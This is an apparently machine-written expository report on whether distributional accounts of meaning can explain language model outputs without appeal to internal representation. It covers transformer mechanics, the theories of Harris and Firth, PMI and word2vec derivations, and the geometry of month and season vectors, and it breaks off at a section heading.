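# Whether Distributional and Structural Accounts of Meaning Explain Language Model Outputs Without Representation

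## Language models and the terms of the question

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Engineers build it as an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. They set the weights by running the program on an enormous body of writing and correcting its predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on models of this kind. Many recent models also train on images and sound, but the philosophical argument has mostly concerned what a model can get from text alone. A model trained only on text completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although its training included no pictures or recordings of France.

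Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what an explanation of that output must include. Some hold that it is enough to describe the patterns words form with other words in the training text. Others hold that the explanation must also say that some state inside the model stands for something, such as France or the relation between a country and its capital. Both sides use "meaning" and "representation" in several senses, so this section first describes how the models work and defines the terms.

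### From prompt to prediction

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" comes to five tokens in a vocabulary that has an entry for each of these common words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity that a model computes as the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it:

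$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

For the France prompt, a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over "the", "a", "located" and thousands of other tokens. A separate rule then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with any one sample from them. With a random draw, the program will sometimes pick a token other than "Paris" for this prompt.

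The model turns a prompt into probabilities through a long calculation on lists of numbers. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for that token. At this point the vector for "France" is the same whatever the surrounding text. The vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer adds something to them. Each layer has two parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and how a second block of units then processes what has arrived at each position. For attention, the model computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's information goes into the current token's vector. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel.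 In the France prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "is", so any relevant information about "capital" and "France" has to reach that position first.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a language model's processing as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open model studied in the paper, has 34 layers, so a five-token prompt fills 170 cells above the embeddings. Each cell holds a vector of 2,560 numbers, and the patterns of numbers in these cells are the model's internal states.

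Researchers can overwrite the vector in a cell and observe how the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model a short quiz in which the correct answer to "France" is "Paris". They then replaced the vector at the country's name with the vector from the same quiz about a different country, and the model gave the other country's capital in 99% of cases. When they replaced the vector for "Russia" with the one for "Japan", the model answered "Tokyo" if the replacement was at layer 21 or below, and "Moscow" if it was at layer 22 or above, because by then the vectors at later tokens already contained the information needed for the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" through two larger open models. For most facts, the vector at the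 name had to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set of layers could usually do the same job.

### Training on text, then on preferences

The model's weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model reads real text and, at each position, gives probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Paris" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if the model gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over as many as trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may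 well add another question, since lists of questions are common in writing.

Developers therefore train the model further, first on sample conversations that show the wanted format and then on human judgments. People rank alternative responses, and the training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Lin points out that this later training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different set of probabilities and leaves no unchanged predictor underneath.

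Millière and Buckner call the inference behind the common remark that a model "just predicts the next token" the redescription fallacy. The remark leaves out the later training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The second mistake matters more here, because many different internal arrangements could achieve a low penalty on the next token. We cannot tell from the objective alone whether a given model's arrangement includes states that stand for things in the world.

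### Three questions about one word

When a language model prints "Paris", we can ask three questions about the output. The first is what caused it, which involves the prompt, the weights, the training that set the weights, and the vectors the model computed. The second is what the internal states that produced it are about. The vector at "France" might be about the country, about the word "France" and the words it tends to appear with, or about nothing. The third is what the printed word means. "Paris" might name a city, so that the finished sentence is true, or it might be only a shape that readers take for a name.

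Ordinary reports of a language model's output do not distinguish the words it produces from meaning and thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" presents the program as a speaker, which implies, without argument, that its words have a meaning and express a thought.

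### Representation, reference and aboutness

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. One example is a woman's memory that her keys are on the hall table. A pattern of activity in her brain carries the memory, she walks to the table because of it, and if her son has moved the keys, the memory is false. Philosophers call the pattern of activity the vehicle. The content is what the pattern represents, in this case that the keys are on the hall table.

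Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, contrasts representations with tree rings. A forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Martínez also separates whether something is a representation from what its content is. Both questions are open for the vector at "France".

Machine learning engineers use "representation" more broadly, to mean any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on, so every vector in the grid qualifies. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage but object when people move from it to claims about what models represent without saying what fixes the content of a state or how the state could be in error. From here on, "representation" has the stricter sense.

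Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it picks out. "Paris" usually picks out the capital of France, but in some conversations it picks out a town in Texas. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, uses this contrast to discuss whether models can refer. Reference is narrower than content. "Paris" and "the capital of France" pick out the same city, yet a person can learn something from hearing that Paris is the capital of France. A word can also have content without reference. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, cites the name "Zeus", which purports to be about someone but picks out no one.

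The general term for being about something is intentionality. It has no special link with intending to do things; a belief or a memory has intentionality as much as a plan does. For language models, the source of the intentionality matters. Speaks calls intentionality derived when the intentionality of something else explains it, and original when nothing else with intentionality does. The needle of a car's fuel gauge has derived intentionality, since it is about the petrol in the tank only because people designed and read it that way. The memory of the keys has original intentionality on the usual view, since it does not depend on anyone interpreting it. (Some writers use "intrinsic" instead of "original", as *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) does.) Derived intentionality is real enough for most purposes, and a fuel gauge can be wrong. So even proof that all of a model's intentionality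 is derived would not show that its sentences mean nothing.

### Distributional and structural accounts

The distribution of a word is the range of contexts in which it occurs, with their frequencies. "Paris" occurs near "France" and "Seine", and fits into many of the same sentences as "Madrid". On a distributional account, a word's meaning, or at least the evidence for its meaning, lies in its distribution. Such accounts began with simple counts of neighbouring words but now cover more than that. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that today's language models are still distributional, because they derive what they have from how words are used in text, however complex the calculation.

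A structural account places the meaning of an item in its relations to other items in a system, and leaves open what those relations are. In chess, for example, a piece is a bishop because of how it may move and capture among the other pieces, so a bottle top can serve as one if the players agree. For a word like "Paris", one candidate relation is inference. If "Paris" names the French city, anyone who accepts that Ada lives in Paris may conclude that she lives in France, even if those two sentences never occur near each other in any text. A distributional account is the special case in which the relations are patterns of co-occurrence. Someone could accept a structural account and still doubt that these patterns are the right relations.

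Distributional and structural accounts of meaning appear to address what the word "Paris" means. Using the distribution of words to explain why a model printed "Paris" is a different task, and success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

### Why the answers come apart

The pasted-vector experiment shows that the vector at the country's name caused the difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo". But the result would look the same whether that vector stood for Japan, for the word "Japan", or for nothing and merely passed on a statistical bias towards "Tokyo".

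A state does not represent information just because an observer can read that information off it. In an earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still represent nothing. Zahedi and colleagues found something similar inside models when they asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given city, such as Dallas. The intermediate step, "Texas", was readable both at the city's name and at the position where the answer forms. Swapping it at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model made no use of it at the answer position.

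A machine's output can be meaningful without any representation in the machine. A photocopier makes meaningful copies of "Paris is the capital of France", though no part of it stands for Paris. It is at least coherent that a machine could have representations but produce meaningless output. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) ties the meaning of words to the intentions of whoever uses them, including intentions to refer to particular things. On that view, a model could have an accurate internal map of Europe and still print meaningless strings if it lacked those intentions. We also learn little about what caused an output from knowing what it means, since a machine that looks up its answer in a stored list and one that works it out can print the same true sentence.

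### The thesis under test

This report examines the claim that the patterns of words in text are enough to explain a language model's outputs without reference to what the model's internal states represent.

The claim that these accounts explain a language model's outputs without representation is about what an explanation needs. It is compatible with internal states, and with an explanation that follows vectors from layer to layer, provided that no step appeals to what a vector is about. Representations may even exist, as long as mentioning them adds nothing to the explanation. The claim also leaves open whether the printed "Paris" refers to a city. But defending it takes more than the slogan about predicting the next token. A defender has to say which patterns in text account for which outputs, and has to fit later training into the account, perhaps as a reweighting of patterns that the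 model had already learned.

A serious argument for the thesis concerns probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some feature of the world from a model's internal states. When a probe succeeds, researchers often report that the model represents the feature. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) objects that patterns of word co-occurrence already carry information about such high-level features, so a probe's success may show only that the model has learned those patterns.

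The case against the thesis rests largely on errors. Suppose a model completes the France prompt with "Lyon". A defender of the thesis will look for the word patterns that made "Lyon" more probable. An opponent will suggest that some state in the model stood for the wrong city, and will predict that correcting that state would also correct other answers that depend on it, such as which river runs through the capital. The thesis is false unless word patterns explain all these mistakes and corrections equally well. If they do, saying that a state stands for a city adds nothing to the explanation.

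## How word counts become a measure of meaning

To explain a model's answers by word patterns, we need to say exactly what those patterns are. The linguists Zellig Harris, in the United States, and J. R. Firth, in London, supplied the starting points in the 1950s. Computer scientists later turned the linguists' remarks about words and contexts into calculations on very large tables, and the embeddings in today's language models descend from those calculations.

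### Harris and description without meaning

*Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defined the distribution of an element as "the sum of all its environments". An element can be a sound, a word or a morpheme, which is the smallest meaningful part of a word. Its environment in an utterance consists of the other elements and their positions. In "the cat purred", the environment of "cat" is "the" before it and "purred" after it.

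Harris claimed that linguists could describe a whole language in this way, and that the description would be complete without any appeal to history or meaning. Most of his cases were grammatical. For example, thinking about what "persist" and "person" mean doesn't show whether each contains one morpheme or two, so Harris looked at how their parts recombine. "Persist" belongs with "consist", "resist", "pertain" and "contain", which share beginnings and endings, so it has two morphemes. "Person" doesn't belong to a set like this, so it has one. Harris also described a way to find the boundaries between morphemes. The linguist takes the first few sounds of an utterance, counts how many different sounds follow them in other utterances, and then repeats the count with one more sound. A peak in the count suggests that a morpheme has just ended. Spelling roughly illustrates this, since almost nothing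 but "n" can follow "gover", but "s", "e", "i" and "m" can all follow "govern".

This programme belonged to American structural linguistics, whose leading figure, Leonard Bloomfield, wanted to study language independently of psychology. It developed alongside behaviourism, which studied observable behaviour and refused to explain it by inner thoughts. As Lenci and Sahlgren recount in *Distributional Semantics*, Bloomfield accepted only observable patterns in language as scientific data and called the statement of meanings "the weak point in language study". Another structuralist, Martin Joos, proposed in 1950 that, for a linguist, a morpheme's meaning is the set of conditional probabilities of its occurring with all other morphemes. Harris fits the behaviourist picture less well, because Nevin, in *A minimalist program for linguistics*, finds in his writings a lifelong concern with how to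 analyse meaning.

Harris objected to using meaning to identify the elements of a language, but he did not deny that meaning influences what people say. He thought that wherever meaning shapes a choice of words, it leaves a regularity in their distribution, which a linguist can describe without referring to meaning. So a complete distributional description would not show that meaning had no influence. A man who says "I need an oculist" because his eyes hurt still says it for that reason, even if a linguist could have predicted "oculist" from the surrounding words.

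Harris's best-known example compares "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, apart from sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but rarely appears in sentences about eye examinations. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". He added that nobody could list all of a word's neighbours, or fully define its meaning from them. His method can be used to estimate roughly how far apart two words are in meaning, but not to work out what either of them means.

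He thought people build new utterances modeled on those they have heard, as logicians did when they formed "analyticity" on the pattern of "periodicity". But he cautioned that a linguist who correctly predicts such a word has not shown that the pattern already existed in anyone's brain. Similarly, a table of word statistics might predict a language model's output very well and still be a poor description of how the model produces it.

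### Firth and the company of words

The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. His example was "ass", which in the English of his day often appeared with "silly" and after "don't be such an". Firth called this habitual co-occurrence collocation and counted it as part of a word's meaning. "Milk" often occurs with "cow" but not with "tigress", so collocation alone distinguishes the two animal words.

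For Firth, though, collocation was only one of several levels of meaning. He also wanted to describe grammar, sound and what he called the context of situation, meaning the speakers, what they are doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. Like the American structuralists, he distrusted explanations based on inner mental states and preferred to treat words as acts and habits, but he saw those acts as part of a setting. He remarked that talking birds can make some of the sounds of speech without producing any speech.

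Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue in *What company do words keep?* that Harris and Firth had distinct theories, though textbooks usually cite them together as founders of one. The difference matters for a program that learns from text alone, because text contains Harris's environments but lacks most of Firth's context of situation. Firth's slogan therefore gives less support to learning meaning from text than its popularity suggests.

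### Evidence of meaning, or meaning itself

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Lenci (2008) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*.

In the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, the contexts in which a word appears are evidence of its meaning. Whatever meaning is, it affects which words people combine, so researchers can infer similarities of meaning from those combinations. The strong version adds that these contexts help cause meaning. Each sentence in which a person meets "cat" adds to an abstract summary of the word's contexts, and this summary is at least part of what the person has in mind when using the word. The psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles proposed a theory of this kind in 1991.

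Some theorists go further and hold that a word's relations to other words are its meaning. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, traces this view to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word has a value only through its differences from other words in the same language. The French "mouton" and the English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but their values differ because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Sahlgren concludes that distributional models capture the meanings that are in the text, not those in people's heads or in the world.

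None of these positions yet explains outputs without representation. The weak hypothesis treats word patterns as effects of meaning, so it can hardly show that meaning plays no part in producing them. The strong hypothesis, as Lenci states it, is a theory of how mental representations form, so it presupposes them. Sahlgren's version leaves out both the mind and the world, but it is a theory of what words mean, not of why a speaker or a program produces them.

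### From counts to vectors

The weak hypothesis is enough to start a calculation. In a hypothetical collection of a million sentences, "cat" and "dog" each occur in 20,000 and "purr" in 1,000. "Cat" and "purr" occur together in 400 sentences, and "dog" and "purr" in 4. Dividing these counts by a million gives P(cat) = P(dog) = 0.02, P(purr) = 0.001, P(cat, purr) = 0.0004 and P(dog, purr) = 0.000004.

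Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up with everything. "Cat" occurs with "the" far more often than with "purr", yet "the" tells us almost nothing about cats. The usual remedy is to compare each count with chance. If "cat" and "purr" fell into sentences independently, both would occur in the same sentence with probability 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 20 times in the million. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed probability and this chance level:

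$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

For "cat" and "purr" the ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. For "dog" and "purr" the ratio is 0.2, and the logarithm is about −1.6. A logarithm of zero means the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) compares vectors built from the bare ratio with vectors built from its logarithm, PMI, and finds that simple vector arithmetic completes analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan" much more reliably with PMI.

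For a fuller table, suppose that "car" also occurs in 20,000 sentences, and that "vet", "fur" and "garage" each occur in 1,000, like "purr". For every cell, we would then expect both words to appear together in 20 sentences by chance. Each cell below gives an invented count, with its PMI in brackets.

| | purr | vet | fur | garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 400 (3.0) | 200 (2.3) | 200 (2.3) | 10 (−0.7) |
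| **dog** | 4 (−1.6) | 300 (2.7) | 200 (2.3) | 10 (−0.7) |
| **car** | 40 (0.7) | 4 (−1.6) | 2 (−2.3) | 400 (3.0) |

Engineers often replace negative PMI values with zero, partly because a pair of words that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, add a psychological reason, which is that people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but struggle to come up with words that do not, such as "desert". After this change, the rows, which are the vectors for the words, are (3.0, 2.3, 2.3, 0) for "cat", (0, 2.7, 2.3, 0) for "dog" and (0.7, 0, 0, 3.0) for "car".

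Real tables are too big to use comfortably in this form. Levy and Goldberg's table for English Wikipedia had 189,533 words along each side, which makes almost 36 billion cells, most of them empty. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, shrinks such a table by replacing its columns with a much smaller number of new ones. Each new column is a weighted mixture of the old ones, with the weights set so that the original table can be reconstructed as closely as possible. In the small table, "vet" and "fur" have nearly the same pattern, high for both animals and zero for "car", so a single mixed column could replace both with little loss. Compression can also give two words similar vectors when they share few neighbours, provided that their neighbours have similar patterns of counts.

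The last step compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. We multiply the matching entries, add up the results (the sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. The small table needs no compression, so we can use its rows directly:

$$\cos(\text{cat},\text{dog}) = \frac{(3.0)(0) + (2.3)(2.7) + (2.3)(2.3) + (0)(0)}{4.42 \times 3.55} \approx 0.73$$

With no negative entries, the cosine runs from 0, for words with no neighbours in common, to 1, for words with neighbours in the same proportions. "Cat" and "car" score only 0.15, entirely because both occur with "purr", which is also used of engines. These figures depend on the modeller's choices as well as the text. If we had kept the negative values, the same counts would have given "cat" and "dog" a cosine of about 0.41.

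### Latent semantic analysis and word2vec

The first large systems of this kind were used to search documents. Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It weights the counts, using a different formula from PMI, and compresses the table by singular value decomposition. A search for "car" can then find a document that mentions only "automobile". In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais proposed the same method as a theory of how people learn what words mean, which is a clear case of the strong hypothesis. The approach had some success in matching human behaviour. Boleda (2026), in an encyclopaedia entry also titled *Distributional Semantics*, reports that distances between word vectors match people's judgments that "cord" is like "string" and unlike "smile". They also fit the finding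 that people respond faster to "doctor" just after reading "hospital".

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns word vectors without building a table of co-occurrence counts. In its best-known form, it gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour. The program moves through the text a word at a time. For each real pair, such as "cat" with "purr" nearby, it adjusts the two vectors to increase their dot product. It then pairs "cat" with a few words drawn at random and adjusts the vectors to reduce those dot products. After billions of small adjustments, words with similar neighbours tend to have similar vectors.

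In 2014 Levy and Goldberg worked out what this training aims at. Let x be the dot product for one pair, n the number of times the pair really occurs, N the number that chance predicts, and k the number of random neighbours drawn for each real one. The training meets the pair about n times as a real example and about kN times as a random one. Its score for the pair is

$$n \log \sigma(x) + kN \log \sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

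where σ(x) is the probability that the program assigns to the pair's being real. The score is highest when that probability equals the true share of real examples, n/(n + kN). Solving for x gives

$$x = \log \frac{n}{N} - \log k = \text{PMI} - \log k$$

With the same numbers for "cat" and "purr" and a k of 5, the pair appears in training 400 times as a real pair and about 100 times as a random one. The best probability is therefore 0.8, and the best dot product is about 1.4, which is the pair's PMI of 3.0 minus 1.6, the log of k. Since the same holds for every pair, training word2vec means searching for two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the whole PMI table, minus a constant. Mathematicians call this factorising the table.

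The factorisation is only approximate. The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which is impossible with a few hundred numbers per word because the same vector for "cat" is used in all its pairs. Common pairs weigh more in the score, so most of the error falls on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg found that, with k set to 1, word2vec's score was 31.4% away from the best possible value when each vector had 100 numbers and 7.4% away when it had 1,000. They also tested the counting method, which did about as well as word2vec or slightly better at judging word similarity, though compressed count vectors did worse on analogies.

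*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes the compromise more exactly. It explains that word2vec learns the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a table very close to the PMI table. The length of the vectors sets how many patterns it keeps, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) notes that longer vectors add progressively finer ones. GloVe, another popular method from the same years, also belongs to the PMI family, according to *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024). For these systems, the claim that word statistics are a complete explanation comes close to a mathematical result, because someone with the table of counts could calculate at least a good approximation of the vectors without knowing what any of the words mean.

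### What the measure misses

A cosine of 0.73 means that two words occur in similar contexts, but context can be defined in more than one way. Sahlgren compared two models of the same ten million words of English school texts. The first recorded which words appeared in the same stretches of about 150 words, and it mostly grouped words that occur together. Its nearest neighbours for "knife" included "cut" and "blade", but also "Noni" and "Nimuk", the names of a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife plays a key role. The second recorded the two words on either side of each word, and it grouped words that could replace each other, placing "knife" near "spoon", "hammer", "shovel" and "hat".

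Opposites can often take each other's place in a sentence. "The soup is too hot" and "The soup is too cold" are both good English, and "hot" and "cold" share so many contexts that their vectors are close together. Sahlgren grants that simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, but replies that people also judge words to be similar quickly and consistently, without first asking what kind of similarity is meant. This is a fair defence of the cosine as a measure of similarity, but a high cosine still does not show whether two words are synonyms or opposites. The fault may lie more in how the distribution is summarised than in the distribution itself. A sentence such as "It was too hot, so she let it cool" distinguishes the opposites, but a table of word pairs discards the order and combination of words that make the sentence informative.

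The philosopher David Lewis raised a deeper objection to any theory that explains meaning only in terms of language. "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics", he wrote in a passage Lenci quotes. A sentence's truth conditions are what the world has to be like for it to be true. "Rex is a cat" is true only if Rex is a cat, and if he is, "Rex is a dog" is false. We can't derive either of these facts from a cosine of 0.73 between "cat" and "dog". Cosine is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that every cat is an animal but not every animal is a cat.

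Sahlgren considers this kind of criticism irrelevant because, in a structuralist theory, the only meanings are relations between words. This protects the theory by narrowing what "meaning" covers, but it does not answer Lewis's question about truth. A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of France wants a true answer. Text also has gaps that matter for truth. Lenci describes experiments he ran with Marco Baroni in which distributional models had trouble recovering the parts of objects or their typical colours, such as the yellow of bananas. This is probably because people seldom write down what everyone can see.

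A more practical weakness is that these methods give each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the computer device. Boleda points out that combining this vector with the one for "ran" or "broke" can bring out one sense or the other, but the older methods could do this only to a limited extent, and they handled whole sentences badly.

### From fixed vectors to transformers

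Current language models largely overcome that limit. They are transformers, networks built around the attention mechanism described earlier. Boleda compares their set of starting embeddings to the older word vectors and calls it, in effect, the model's lexicon. Unlike the older methods, a transformer then uses its layers to adjust these embeddings to the context, so the token "mouse" ends up with different numbers after "The cat chased the" than after "She plugged in the".

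Boleda regards language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, which is a reasonable description of their pretraining. During pretraining, a model's only evidence is which tokens occur in which contexts. It learns to estimate the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, which is the kind of conditional probability Joos had in mind. Harris had already allowed that an entire discourse could serve as an environment. The description fits later training on human preferences less well, because a person's ranking of two answers is not a fact about where words occur in existing text.

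In principle, we could also write this distribution as a table, with a row for every possible preceding text and a column for every token. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, preceding texts of just five tokens would need more than 10²³ rows, and almost none of those texts have ever been written, so we couldn't fill the table by counting. The model has to calculate the relevant row instead, often for a prompt that nobody has typed before.

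Levy and Goldberg derived the best value for every dot product in word2vec from the counts alone. The same kind of derivation for a transformer gives only the best probabilities, not which of the many possible internal arrangements produces them.

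## How word statistics shape the geometry inside a model

Researchers keep finding the same few internal arrangements in different models, although many others are possible. The vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and those for years lie along a curve. A weighted sum of the numbers in a city's vector gives a good estimate of its latitude or longitude. In 2026 Dhruva Karkada and colleagues also reported all of these patterns in simple word embeddings, and proved that in embeddings they follow from how often words occur together.

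### Circles, curves and maps

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the circles by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal states into recurring components. The researchers grouped components that pointed in similar directions and plotted what each group contained. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring. The days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B, a more capable open model. A vector in these models has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a ring is visible only when the vectors are projected onto the right plane. Researchers usually find that plane by computing the vectors' principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

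To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 125 of 144 right, and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 143. The researchers then moved the starting month to another month's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the other month's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector. The circle can also form in a model that can't do calendar sums. GPT-2 has one, but it got only 10 of the 144 right, slightly fewer than guessing months at random would give.

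The maps come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures to Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes, which estimate a coordinate or a date as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and tested them on held-out names. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest. For historical figures' years of death, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. The maps were much less accurate at smaller scales, and the best score for locations within New York City was 0.36.

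Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If a vector recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's average coordinates during fitting and produce a decent map from a model that had none. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out at a time. The probes did worse on the left-out countries but still clearly better than chance, and tended to place them in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the layout was in the model.

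### Why regular counts give a circle

Karkada and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table closely related to pointwise mutual information. For words i and j, with separate probabilities P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> and a joint probability P<sub>ij</sub>, the entry is

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\frac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}$$

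The numerator is the difference between the observed probability and the probability expected by chance, and the denominator is their average. A pair that co-occurs exactly as often as expected by chance gets 0. If a pair co-occurs 1.5 times as often as expected, M* is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41, so the two values are nearly equal. They differ for extreme pairs, because M* always stays between −2 and 2. "Cat" and "purr", which co-occurred 20 times as often as expected in the earlier example, have an M* of 1.8 and a PMI of 3.0.

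The central assumption concerns families of words such as the months. Suppose each month has a position x on the calendar. Then the entry for two months depends only on the distance between their positions:

$$M^\star_{ij} = C\big(\text{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

Here C can be almost any function of distance. January and February get the same value as November and December, and so do December and January, because the calendar wraps round. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the value unchanged. It is a strong assumption, but it fits Wikipedia well. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked it on a 17-million-word sample. Averaging the values of all pairs of months the same distance apart accounted for 87% of the variation.

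Four seasons are enough to show how the circle arises. Let M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for adjacent seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **spring** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **summer** | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **autumn** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of four numbers that keeps its pattern when we multiply it by the table. Only its size changes, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0). The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, the spring row gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the other two rows give −1 and 0. We get the same list back, so its eigenvalue is 1.0. The table has four such patterns:

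| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.6 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 |

These patterns are waves over the year. The two with eigenvalue 1.0 each rise and fall once, a season apart, like a cosine and a sine. The last one rises and falls twice.

To turn the patterns into vectors for the seasons, we scale each pattern to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1.0 give winter the coordinates (0.71, 0), spring (0, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0) and autumn (0, −0.71), which are the corners of a square. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.32 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the square into a saddle. The months form a similar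 saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringles crisp.

Changing the numbers in the table would make the square larger or smaller, but it would remain the dominant shape as long as adjacent seasons co-occurred more than opposite ones.

For a family of |S| evenly spaced words on a loop, Karkada and colleagues prove that the centred vector for word i is

$$\bar{w}_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{|S|}}\,\Big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(k_1 x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(k_1 x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(k_2 x_i),\ \dots\Big]$$

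Each k is the frequency of a wave and each λ is its eigenvalue. These are the waves that Fourier analysis uses to break up any repeating signal, and we can calculate the eigenvalues directly from C. On Wikipedia, M* falls roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows. With a C of that form, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle and the faster waves add small ripples. The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough to reproduce the table in full and, for simplicity, that the table has no negative eigenvalues. Real tables have them, and a version of the proof in the paper's appendix allows for this.

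Years do not form a cycle, so their waves must fit between two ends and trace an open curve. A linear probe can recover a date because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line, and a year's position along that line gives its date. A few slow waves give a rough date, and each faster wave makes it more precise. The same reasoning applies to places, with waves running across a map in two directions.

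### Testing the prediction

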